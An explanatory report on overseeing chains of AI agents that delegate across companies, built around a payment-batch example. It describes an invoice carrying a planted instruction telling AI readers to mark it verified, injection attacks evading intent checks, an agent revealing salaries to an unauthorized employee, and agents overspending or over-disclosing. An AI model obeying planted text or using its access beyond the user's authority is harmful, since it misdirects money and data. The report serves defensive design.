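# Overseeing chains of AI agents that delegate across organizations and vendors

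## What a delegation chain is and what can get lost in it

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and takes actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or moving money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes such software an agent. The software plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Many agents can also ask another agent for help, and the second agent may ask a third. A delegation chain is the series of handoffs from the person who set the task to the agent that finally acts.

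The originating user is the person or organization at the start of the chain, and every later agent is supposed to act for that user. A hop is a step from one agent to the next. At each hop, one agent gives the next a handoff, which is a message and any accompanying files or data. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents.

All of this can happen inside one company, and it already does in software development, where coding assistants start worker agents that handle parts of a job in parallel. Things get harder when different companies build and run the agents, but firms have ordinary reasons to want that. Reid and colleagues describe a growing market of suppliers that sell agents as a service, so a company can have a customer-service agent without employing anyone who could build one. Some jobs also need a system that only another firm controls.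 A bank, for example, will not give a customer's software unrestricted access to its ledger, but the bank's own agent can take requests and keep the rest private. Hiding an agent's memory and internal logic from its partners likewise protects data and intellectual property, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*.

These chains are still new. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. In customer-facing systems that passed work between agents, the first agent usually gave the next one the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Agents in a chain that crosses vendors may not receive the full context.

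### A batch of 40 payments

Suppose a finance manager asks an assistant from vendor A to check 40 supplier payments and prepare the batch, to pay nothing before approval, and to keep bank details inside the finance team. The last two instructions are constraints, limits that the originating user sets. The assistant has no special skill with invoices, so it calls an invoice-checking agent that vendor B runs. Vendor B's agent compares the invoices with the orders, then calls the bank's payment agent to confirm the payees' accounts and load the batch.

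| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The instruction and the assistant's replies | What the assistant told vendor B, and whether vendor B called anyone else |
| Vendor A's assistant | The instruction, the invoices and vendor B's answer | Vendor B's model, prompt and tools, and its exchange with the bank |
| Vendor B's invoice checker | The assistant's handoff and the bank's answer | The manager's own words, unless the assistant passes them on |
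| Bank's payment agent | Vendor B's request, the credential attached to it and the company's account | The manager's instruction, and whether anyone has approved the batch |

This can go wrong even if nobody misbehaves. The assistant might sum up the job for vendor B as "validate these 40 payments and get them ready to go", which is a fair summary except that it omits the approval condition. Vendor B's agent then asks the bank to process the batch, and the bank's agent pays. Reid and colleagues include "authorise payment" among the terms that companies should define jointly before their agents use them, because two agents can share a word, or even a labeled field in a form, and attach different meanings to it. They call the result a silent failure. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, so neither raises an error.

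The constraint on bank details causes a problem sooner, because vendor B's agent needs the account number to check that an invoice carries the right one, and vendor B is not part of the finance team. The manager may have meant to exclude vendor B, or only to stop the details from circulating around the office. The assistant has to guess which, mask the numbers or ask the manager.

In October 2026 Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot of a simpler arrangement, in which agents pay business invoices with no human authentication step. BILL's agent receives instructions on what to pay and how, along with a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details, and Billtrust enables the payment to go through using Visa's technology (Business Standard, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, 2026). The agents handle approved invoices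 (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026). Approval therefore comes before the agent starts, so these agents, unlike those in the example, don't have to pass "wait for approval" from one to the next.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how fast an instruction decays as a chain grows. It treats each hop as a relationship between a principal and an agent who knows things the principal does not. If each hop loses a share ε of the principal's intent, the share lost after k hops is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 3 percent, a chain of five agents loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten about 26 percent. The three agents in the payment example would lose just under 9 percent.

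The 3 percent is an assumed value, and the formula also assumes that the loss is constant and that no later agent repairs it. Real chains can do better, since an agent that notices a gap can ask about it, or worse, since a constraint tends to be lost entirely rather than in part. For example, a payment agent that receives 91 percent of the manager's intent will still pay too early if the missing part includes the words "before approval".

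### What changes between companies

Inside one company, a single directory can list every employee and program, and a single policy store can record what each is allowed to do. The manager's approval would be an entry that every agent could look up. The set of systems whose identities and permissions one organization administers is usually called a trust domain. The payment example crosses several trust domains, and at each crossing the receiving side has to decide whether to honor a request from a party it does not administer. The service or agent that makes this decision is the relying party.

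Reece (2026) breaks the decision into several questions in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual draft circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes internet protocols. The bank would ask which program is making the request, what it may do, who gave it that authority and through how many intermediaries, and for which person it ultimately acts. It would also ask whether it can settle all this without contacting the finance manager's company at the moment of the call. Reece finds that existing mechanisms can settle some of these questions within one trust domain, but that none can settle all of them between organizations. Many depend on a shared identity provider, a shared policy store or an agreement that the two sides made in advance.

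The bank usually gets a token, a signed or secret piece of data that the recipient accepts as proof of identity or permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. A token may let the bank confirm that a request came from vendor B but not whether the finance manager wants the batch paid today.

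The companies also can't see one another's models or prompts (the standing instructions that each operator gives its agent), and the common protocols are built on that assumption. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard, connects AI applications to tools and data sources. Vendor A's assistant could use it to read invoices from the company's accounting system. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another through a published card that describes its abilities, give it a task and receive the result. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the calling agent sees the card, a task number and the task's successive states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

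Each company also keeps only its own records, so no party sees the whole chain. Vendor A logs what its assistant did, vendor B logs the invoice check, and the bank logs the payment. Reid and colleagues observe that such logs are not linked by default. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, found none that makes three companies' logs consistent or even puts them in compatible formats.

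Contracts help with some of this. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organization governs, systems in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no common authority. The payment example falls between these categories because the finance manager's company has agreements with vendor A and the bank, but perhaps none with vendor B, which the assistant chose. Mistakes are also harder to undo across organizations. Once money or data has gone to another organization, the sender cannot take it back alone and has to rely on cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which are far slower than the agents.

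Hostile text can enter at any hop. In a prompt injection, an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a fraudulent supplier could add a line to an invoice telling any AI reader to mark the invoice as verified. If vendor B's agent complies, the supplier has in effect used the finance manager's authority, which is a version of an old security problem called the confused deputy. Vendor A sees only that the invoice came back as verified and cannot inspect vendor B's defenses against prompt injection.

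Much of the problem would remain even with better defenses against injection. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, considers what would be left to solve if no agent could be tricked by what it reads. Someone would still have to establish whether each agent had a right to the data it fetched, whether the user may see the combined result, and what happens to work in progress when a permission ends halfway through. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the last problem that requires no attacker or unusual software. A buyer authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices that the figure should have been $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal above the new one.

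### Four guarantees at the last hop

The finance manager cannot watch all of this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that distance between the original intent and the final action can leave an "accountability vacuum", and doubts that anyone can reasonably expect a user to audit agents several hops away. An overseer therefore needs guarantees that still hold at the last agent:

1. Authority stays within what the originating user granted. The bank's agent cannot pay a 41st supplier because someone along the way asked it to.
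2. Constraints still govern the action. The batch waits for approval, and the bank details stay where the manager wanted them.
3. The work serves the user's purpose. The manager wants to catch wrong, duplicate and fraudulent invoices before money leaves the account.
4. A third party can reconstruct the record: what each agent did, for whom and on whose authority.

Some of the four can easily be preserved while others are lost. An agent with the authority to release payments can release them an hour too early. A batch can be held for approval as required, but after a check so careless that the approval means nothing. A payment can be correct in every respect even though nobody can later show who authorized it.

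*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for chains of agents in US federal agencies, includes close counterparts of all four among its seven formal properties. Its example has higher stakes than an invoice. One agency's intake agent delegates to a contractor's agent, which queries a medical database at a cloud provider and passes the results to another agency's decision-support agent. That last agent recommends denying a citizen's benefits because of a misread laboratory value. Patil contends that no existing system could determine who authorized access to the records, at which step the value was misread, or whether the citizen's original request was preserved along the chain.

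### Permissions and intentions

Software can check some of these guarantees much more easily than others. A permission is a rule about actions, and a program can compare a requested action with a list. If vendor A's assistant may read invoices and create draft batches, the program can refuse to let it give vendor B any other rights. The rule that authority may shrink at a hop but never grow is called attenuation, and a program can test it without understanding invoices. Intentions are harder to check because they concern what an action is for, and the evidence for them is mostly ordinary language.

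Careful design can turn part of an intention into a permission. "Pay nothing before approval" becomes enforceable if the bank accepts drafts from vendor B but releases money only on the manager's own approval. According to Reece, this works across organizations only if no intermediary can drop the requirement, the approval covers one specific action rather than a whole session, and the relying party can verify the approval when the action is due. The scheme also assumes that the agents have no other access to the account. If the assistant can reach the manager's stored banking password, it can bypass the limits on its token.

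Bank details can be partly protected. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work with placeholders while separate software inserts the real values, and only those that a given recipient may have. Someone must still decide whether vendor B may have the bank details.

The instruction "Check 40 payments" can't be translated into permissions at all, because an agent that marks all 40 as correct without reading them can use the same permissions as one that examines every line.

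Patil tried to have software judge intention anyway, by comparing the wording of each delegated subtask with the original request and looking for contradictions. An off-the-shelf language model caught 1.7 percent of malicious delegations. After training on 190 examples from government work, it caught 88.3 percent. But the intent check stopped only 3 of 23 attacks that had been deliberately reworded. The sample is small, but the result fits Patil's broader argument that no fixed procedure can classify intentions in free language without error. That argument rests partly on an analogy with a theorem about computer programs, and Patil does not present it as a formal proof. The checks on permitted actions held up under the same stress tests, provided that a trusted central service signs every delegation. In the payment example, an attacker with the right phrasing still couldn't release the batch,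 but could get a false invoice into it, marked as checked and waiting for the manager's approval.

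## The confused deputy and the theory of delegated authority

The fraudulent supplier who slips an instruction into an invoice exploits a weakness that operating-system designers encountered in the 1970s. Norm Hardy, one of those designers, described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper is a lightly altered account of an event about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

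Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also made the compiler record which parts of the programming language people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write to STAT, they gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held BILL, the company's billing records. A user who had learned that name gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

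Checking the compiler's identity more carefully would not have helped. The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler had permission to write to BILL. The user lacked that permission, but the operating system could not detect that the user had chosen the file.

Hardy considers whether the compiler should have screened file names. The compiler can't refuse every file in another directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users may legitimately write there. Banning only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was originally correct, but it became dangerous when the compiler received a wider permission for an unrelated purpose.

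Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare authorized it to write statistics and the user authorized it to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use, so that a request to open BILL under the user's authority would fail. Some programs soon needed more than two hats. Vendor B's invoice checker would need one for vendor B and one for each customer it serves.

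### Handing over the permission with the name

Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT and receive another from the user for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL could not direct the debugging output to BILL, so the compiler would not need a list of forbidden names.

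Most systems instead use access lists, which record who may use each object, and programs refer to objects by plain names. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace the confusion to this separation of names from permissions. When a deputy receives the two by separate routes, it can end up applying one party's permission to an object that another party chose. The compiler's permission was also ambient authority, meaning that the compiler had it from its surroundings and used it without selecting it.

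In the payment example, the bank could give the finance manager a capability to load draft batches on one account. The manager would pass it to vendor A's assistant, which would pass it to vendor B's agent. A forged invoice might still mislead vendor B's agent, but the agent could not access another customer's account, because it would hold no capability for one.

Critics have long objected that holders can pass capabilities to anyone and that nobody can revoke them. Miller and colleagues answer both objections for systems in which the software platform manages every reference. In these systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so cutting its connections to other programs stops it from passing capabilities to them. To keep access revocable, the owner hands out a capability for a forwarder, which relays requests to the real object. Switching off the forwarder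 ends access for the recipient and for anyone who later received the capability.

The forwarder also works between companies, since vendor A could run one as a service. Confinement is harder there because a permission that crosses the internet is usually a token, and Miller and colleagues note that in one such scheme a holder may give a copy to anybody.

Capabilities also work best when someone knows in advance which objects a job will need. Hardy's user knew where the debugging output should go, but an agent often learns what it needs as it works. The plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists among the basic difficulties. The user then has to grant broad access at the start or answer requests as they come.

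Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. Under this definition, a protected object is safe if the attacker cannot affect what ends up in it, or could have written the same thing there directly. They proved that capabilities do not guarantee this, even in a very small programming language. Capabilities prevent an attacker from choosing the object, as Tymshare's user chose BILL, but not from choosing what the deputy writes to an object it properly holds. A supplier can therefore inflate the amount on an invoice even though vendor B's agent is authorized to load the batch.

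Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and does not write values with low labels to protected objects. Full tracking stops every confused deputy attack in their small language, but it would also block influence that people want. For example, a bill has to depend on the work the customer submitted, and a payment on the invoice. The scheme therefore lets programmers mark a step as endorsed, meaning the deputy deliberately accepts outside influence there. For the 40 payments, the endorsed step would be the invoice check, so safety would again depend on how good the check is.

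### Judging the caller and the deputy together

The other classical answer keeps ordinary names but grants a request only if everyone involved in it has the necessary right. Java, a programming language once used for code that web browsers ran from untrusted sites, applied this rule to chains of procedure calls. Abadi and Fournet explain in *Access Control based on Execution History* that a piece of code can use only the permissions that all the code in the current chain of calls has. At Tymshare, this rule would have stopped the write because the user lacked permission for BILL. It also protects older library code whose authors never thought about security, without requiring a rewrite.

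The rule blocks useful work when applied strictly. It would have kept the compiler from writing to STAT, since the user had no permission for that file either. It would also keep a bank's agent from making necessary changes to a ledger that customers may not change. Java therefore lets trusted code re-enable some of its own permissions. Abadi and Fournet call this dangerous without adequate checking, and Hardy's problem can recur at each such exception.

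The rule also misses the influence of services that have already finished. Suppose vendor A's assistant asks vendor B to check the invoices, receives the answer "all 40 verified", and then calls the bank itself. Vendor B no longer appears in the chain of calls, although its answer determined what the assistant did next. Abadi and Fournet propose keeping a history of the code that has run. When a piece of code runs, the current rights are limited to those it shares with everything before it. This limit remains after the code finishes, until some later code deliberately restores its own rights. Under this scheme, an agent that consulted dozens of outside services would soon have few rights left, unless something kept restoring them.

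### A calculus of who speaks for whom

*ACLs don't* argues that access lists cannot correctly decide whether to allow a request whenever more than two parties are involved, as in the payment example, which has four, because the necessary information gets lost from one message to the next. One remedy is to include the whole chain in the requester's name, so that the list can distinguish "vendor B" from "vendor B, for vendor A's assistant, for the manager".

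*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic for this. A principal is anyone or anything that can make a request, such as a person, a program or a cryptographic key. Let M be the finance manager, A the assistant and B vendor B's agent.

- "M says *pay*" means that M makes the request *pay*.
- "B speaks for M" means that whatever B says counts as said by M too.
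- "B quoting M" is B claiming that M made a request. B says that M says *pay*.
- "B for M" is B making the same claim with a delegation from M behind it, normally a certificate that M has signed.

Quoting someone is very different from acting for them. Wallach and Felten point out in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (1998) that a quotation doesn't guarantee that the quoted party said anything. They also show that Java's stack inspection amounts to constructing a proof in this calculus.

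Suppose vendor B's agent asks the bank to release the batch before the manager has approved it. If the manager has declared that B speaks for M, the bank concludes from "B says *pay*" that M says *pay*, so it pays. The bank cannot distinguish vendor B's request from the manager's own.

If vendor B only quotes, the bank receives "B says that A says that M says *pay*". A bank that accepts this relies entirely on B's word, so one false statement from B is enough to move the money.

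Acting for someone takes more steps. Here the request is *load*, which places the batch in the bank's system as a draft:

1. M says that A is M's delegate.
2. A, quoting M, says that B is a delegate of "A for M".
3. B says that "A for M" says *load*.
4. The bank concludes that "B for (A for M)" says *load*.

The bank can put this compound principal on its list for *load*. For *pay*, the list can require both the same chain and M's own signature, expressed as a conjunction in the calculus. The early request then fails because M has not signed *pay*.

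"B for (A for M)" is a stronger claim than "(B for A) for M", because the weaker one does not require B to have any evidence that A is M's delegate, or even that M exists. The fairly general version of the problem that Abadi and colleagues first posed takes exponential time to decide, so their practical version ignores the brackets and compares the requester's chain with the list entry, name by name. The two must have the same length, so if vendor B passed the job to a fourth party, the request would no longer match unless the bank had explicitly allowed for extra hops.

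The bank also has to recognize vendor B, which the assistant may have chosen a minute earlier. The calculus lets the bank list a group, such as "any certified invoice checker", instead of B and accept a certificate of membership from an issuer it trusts. But the calculus leaves out timestamps and expiry dates, so it can't represent a user lowering a spending limit halfway through a negotiation.

### What language models change

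Tool-using agents bring Hardy's problem back, according to Surapani and colleagues, because the party that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem for agents. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, each linking a party to something it may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource on a user's request although

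(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, and it complies.

The definition fits the overwriting of BILL, but read literally, it also fits the compiler's harmless writing to STAT and every change a bank's agent makes to the ledger for a customer. These cases differ in whether the resource's owner meant the deputy to use its access for such callers, and R does not record that intent.

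AI agents differ from the Tymshare case in three ways. First, their behavior is partly random. Siu and colleagues model an agent's next action as a sample from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt, the agent's memory and what has happened so far. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten BILL every time someone tried it, so one test could have exposed the flaw, but an agent might refuse a request 99 times and comply the next time. That is a strong reason to put the check in the service, where the same request gets the same answer.

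Requests may also arrive as ordinary text, because an agent reads instructions and data in the same stream. Tymshare's user, by contrast, typed a file name where the compiler expected one. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from information that may authorize one. For instance, a trusted directory can supply a recipient's address without having the authority to approve sending that person a document.

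This line is hard to draw precisely, even in theory. Siu and colleagues consider a cooking agent that reads a recipe online. The agent should follow "bake at 350°F", but not a line in the recipe that specifies which of the user's payment cards to use. They class following the second instruction as a violation, even though paying serves the user's task. Yet their combined formula for a secure action accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so its test of sources would allow the card instruction too. The formula also requires knowing which piece of text caused the action. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that identifies this text, and acknowledge that real systems may only approximate it.

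Third, the chain now crosses trust domains. Tymshare's operating system held all of R, whereas the manager's employer, the bank and vendor B each hold only part of it. Permissions also do not carry over from one company to the next. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may read a document but has no authority to send it to anyone.

### Two questions at every action

A service, such as a bank, that receives a delegated request has to check both whether the agent may perform this kind of action and whether the user is entitled to the object requested.

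| Request from vendor B's agent | May this agent do this kind of thing? | Is the manager entitled to this object? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a draft batch on the company's account | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Load a draft batch on another customer's account | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Close the company's account | No | Yes | Refuse |

If the bank checks only the agent's authority, it allows the second request. Tymshare's operating system made this mistake, and so does the agent that reveals the salaries.

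If the bank checks only the manager's rights, it allows the third. Abadi and colleagues describe lending an agent all of a user's rights as the simplest form of delegation. The risk is that the service grants the agent anything it would have granted the user, without checking whether the agent is a reasonable delegate. An error or an injected instruction at any hop can then affect anything the manager has access to. Abadi and colleagues prefer that the service consider both the user's and the agent's identities. A file server could then refuse to send a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even if the user had logged on there.

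They also describe how a principal can delegate less authority by first adopting a role with fewer powers. The manager, for example, could delegate as "M in the role of invoice preparer". If the bank permits that role only to load drafts, vendor B's agent cannot use it to recover the manager's full powers.

An agent can have permission to act, and be using the right user's authority, and still take a bad action. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking agent that, while ordering ingredients, adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand. The agent is allowed to buy things and the money is the user's, but the user never asked for a skillet. Checking the agent's permission and whose money it spends wouldn't catch this, because neither check depends on the purpose of the task.

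The 1993 calculus leaves purpose out by design. It treats each request as "an uninterpreted proposition symbol", so the proof doesn't depend on the content of the request. Theory of this kind can limit what a chain of agents does with the manager's authority, but it can't ensure that the agents use that authority well.

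## Which guarantees hold for a chain as a whole

Suppose each agent in the payment example has proved its identity, and each service has checked both the agent's permission and the manager's. The chain as a whole will then respect some of the manager's limits but may still break others, depending on what each limit concerns.

### Authority that can only shrink

Limits on authority carry over best. If no hop can add to the authority it receives, the last agent cannot hold more than the manager granted at the start. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns this into a design for companies' agent systems. Every agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the resources it may touch, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions it may not combine. At each hop, software combines the caller's scope with that of the next agent's own role:

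S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A permission survives only if both scopes contain it, while a prohibition from either scope stays in force. If the finance manager grants only "read invoices" and "load drafts", the payment chain works out like this:

| Agent | Actions its own role allows | Actions it can take for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's assistant | Read invoices, load drafts, send email | Read invoices, load drafts |
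| Vendor B's invoice checker | Read invoices, load drafts, release payments | Read invoices, load drafts |
| Bank's payment agent | Load drafts, release payments | Load drafts |

Vendor B's agent may release payments for some other customer, but not for this one.

Infrastructure outside the agents has to do this calculation, because a prompt injection could cause an agent to widen its own scope. A language model can still suggest further restrictions. In one setup in *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of how well teams of agents preserve authorization, a model reads the subtask and proposes restrictions to add to the parent's. Ordinary code then copies the parent's restrictions unchanged, adds the new ones and discards anything that would widen the scope, so a bad proposal can leave the next agent unable to do its job but can't give it more power.

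Muruaga adds a budget that caps delegation depth, cumulative damage potential (the "blast radius"), irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, such as 0.14 for a calendar entry and 0.88 for a production database. An agent can reach a resource only if its score fits within the remaining damage budget.

Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources never grows from one hop to the next. The list of permitted resources can't grow, and neither can the remaining budget, because each agent inherits the running total of what earlier agents have spent. Without that inheritance, an agent that had used up its budget could start a helper with a fresh one. The set can stay the same size, however, so if no agent narrows it, an attacker who takes over the third agent can reach as much as the first agent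 could. The theorem also covers only a single path of delegation. An orchestrator that splits a job among ten agents needs a shared ledger, or each of them might spend the same remaining budget.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) treats the intersection rule as established, whereas Surapani and colleagues regard narrowing at each hop as an intuition that a few early sources share. The mathematics is simple, but its assumptions are harder to meet between companies, because software can test whether one scope is narrower than another only if someone has defined how the two compare. Vendor A's "validate payments" and vendor B's "verify invoices" have no intersection until the companies agree on one. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds delegation rules to an organization's existing permissions, but leaves each field of use to define how its scopes are ordered.

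The proof also assumes trustworthy infrastructure, including a gateway that every action passes through. The payment chain has no such gateway. Infrastructure can also fail without an attacker. Tallam reports that a gateway on one company's production platform sometimes failed to tie a user's session to a workspace and fell back to platform-wide access, which widened the user's authority without anyone requesting it.

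### Actions that are harmful only together

An agent that may read confidential documents and may send email can leak a document without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's forbidden pairs address this. The gateway records which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can then produce a prohibited outcome, on three assumptions:

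- The list covers at least one pair of actions that each prohibited outcome requires.
- The gateway checks actions one at a time, so two agents cannot complete a pair simultaneously.
- The list stays fixed during the session.

The guarantee depends heavily on the list being complete. On InjecAgent, a public set of prompt-injection attacks, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9 percent of the attempts succeeded. The gateway also refuses some legitimate work. With the full set of controls, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, when human approvals were simulated, and 13.9 points fewer without the approvals.

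An attacker can still split the two actions between sessions, because each session starts a new history. The same gap can occur between companies. If vendor B's gateway records the reading and another company's gateway records the sending, neither gateway records both actions.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together. The smallest case has three capabilities, two of which jointly unlock the third. A diagram that only links single capabilities cannot represent this dependency. A rule that forbids combining the two capabilities can capture it, provided that someone thought to list the pair and one gateway monitors both agents.

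No general test for dangerous behavior can replace the list. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a program and does something dangerous if the program finishes. Predicting the danger means predicting whether the program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. With fixed limits on memory and running time, an algorithm exists but is impractical in general. Muruaga's gateway avoids this problem by refusing listed combinations, including harmless ones, instead of predicting what an agent will do.

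Keeping a history of past disclosures can make a guard much more effective in practice. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave a calendar task to an agent built on the model Qwen3-30B. Each disclosure was permitted on its own, but without a guard, the total exceeded what the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every case. An agent built on another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, with or without a guard.

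### A policy about pairs of runs

Even a guard with a complete history cannot enforce some policies. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers slot 10 when a busy block is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when the same block is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both cases, so neither offer looks wrong to the guard. But anyone who knew the pattern could infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

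The policy that forbids this concerns any two runs of the assistant, t and t′. In simplified notation:

if task(t) = task(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′)

D(t) is the private information the assistant may use, in this case which slots are free. α(t) is what the assistant discloses, in this case the slots it offers. If two runs have the same task and the same free slots, the assistant must offer the same slots in both.

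A check that examines one run at a time cannot enforce this guarantee without false alarms. Any single run is consistent with itself, so an assistant that always behaved as it did in that run would comply. A check that never flags a compliant assistant must therefore accept every run, so it never detects a violation. A check that examines single actions has even less information. Pooling every company's logs wouldn't help, because the logs would still cover only one run.

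The theorem applies only where the assistant has discretion. If the user requires the earliest free slot, the calendar determines the correct offer, so one run is enough to check it. A company may also accept false alarms. For example, it could reject every proposal the assistant makes after reading the reasons for busy blocks, which would prevent the leak but also much legitimate scheduling.

Pandey and colleagues used a logic solver, with no language model, to find the smallest violations, and built ten scenarios from the slot 10 and slot 11 case. They ran each scenario three times with each of nine language models as the judge. When the judges reviewed one action at a time, eight of them blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of its 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless control trials. All nine always caught an obvious violation, an injected request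 to forward data outside.

The judges who missed the leak had not been shown the evidence for it. When Pandey and colleagues showed them both runs together, eight judges caught the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17. Comparing runs therefore makes detection possible but does not guarantee it. None of the six published guardrail designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

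In practice, an auditor checks for a leak by running the agent again with only the private fact changed. A language model's output also varies by chance, so a different offer may not indicate a leak, and the auditor needs many runs to gather statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a result still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7 percent. They had reported a leak in their first analysis, but when they read the raw output, they found that the offered slots were identical and that their software had counted a difference in wording. In a chain that crosses vendors, each vendor would also have to process the altered case without triggering real payments or messages.

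Prevention may be easier. If ordinary code removes the reasons from the calendar before handing it over, the next agent's offer cannot depend on them. But that agent may then do a worse job, for example because it no longer knows which meetings could move.

### Permitted sources and a forbidden summary

Combining data creates a similar problem. Tallam's example is the review of a business deal. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could materially change a company's valuation. An orchestrator splits the request into searches for financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memo. The retrieval agent is allowed to search the deal room, where the parties share documents, but not the committee's restricted workspace. The memo is in that workspace and describes a contingent liability, which the company will owe only if some future event occurs. A synthesis agent writes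 the summary from whatever the searches return.

The retrieval agent is allowed to read both the financial records and the legal annexes, but it may lack the authority to combine them for the synthesis agent. For example, the financial records might show an unexplained reserve, and the annexes might describe an unresolved dispute. A summary that connected the two could reveal how much the company expects to pay in a settlement, which the analyst may have no right to know.

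The summary can also fail by leaving something out. Tallam notes that the analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but not to one that seems complete when it omits the memo. In that case every agent has respected its permissions, but the analyst still gets the valuation wrong.

When an agent combines permitted sources, the system must decide whether the user may see the result. Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general. A neural network does the combining, nobody has formally specified its behavior, and agents may discover new sources as they work. A company can still restrict known combinations, track which sources influenced a result and keep that record open to inspection. Muruaga's forbidden pairs would help only if the gateway treated "read financial records" and "read legal annexes" as separate types of action. If it classes both as "read", it cannot distinguish the forbidden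 combination from two ordinary reads.

### How much intent a chain loses

Every agent in a chain can stay within its permissions and the chain can still do the wrong job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* estimates the chance of losing the user's intent as 1 − (1 − ε)^k, where ε is the chance of losing it at each hop and k is the number of hops. If ε is 3 percent, the chance of loss is about 14 percent after five hops and 26 percent after ten.

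Multiplying like this assumes that losses at different hops are independent, but agents built on the same model may misread the same requests. If the same 3 percent of requests confuse every agent, a chain of any length loses only 3 percent. If no request confuses more than one agent, the losses add up to 15 percent over five hops and 30 percent over ten. Assuming independence gives an estimate near the pessimistic end of this range.

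Losses may also differ from hop to hop. If four hops lose 1 percent each and a fifth loses 20 percent, the chain loses about 23 percent. Eliminating the losses at the four better hops would lower that only to 20 percent, so finding the worst handoff matters more than shortening the chain by a hop or two.

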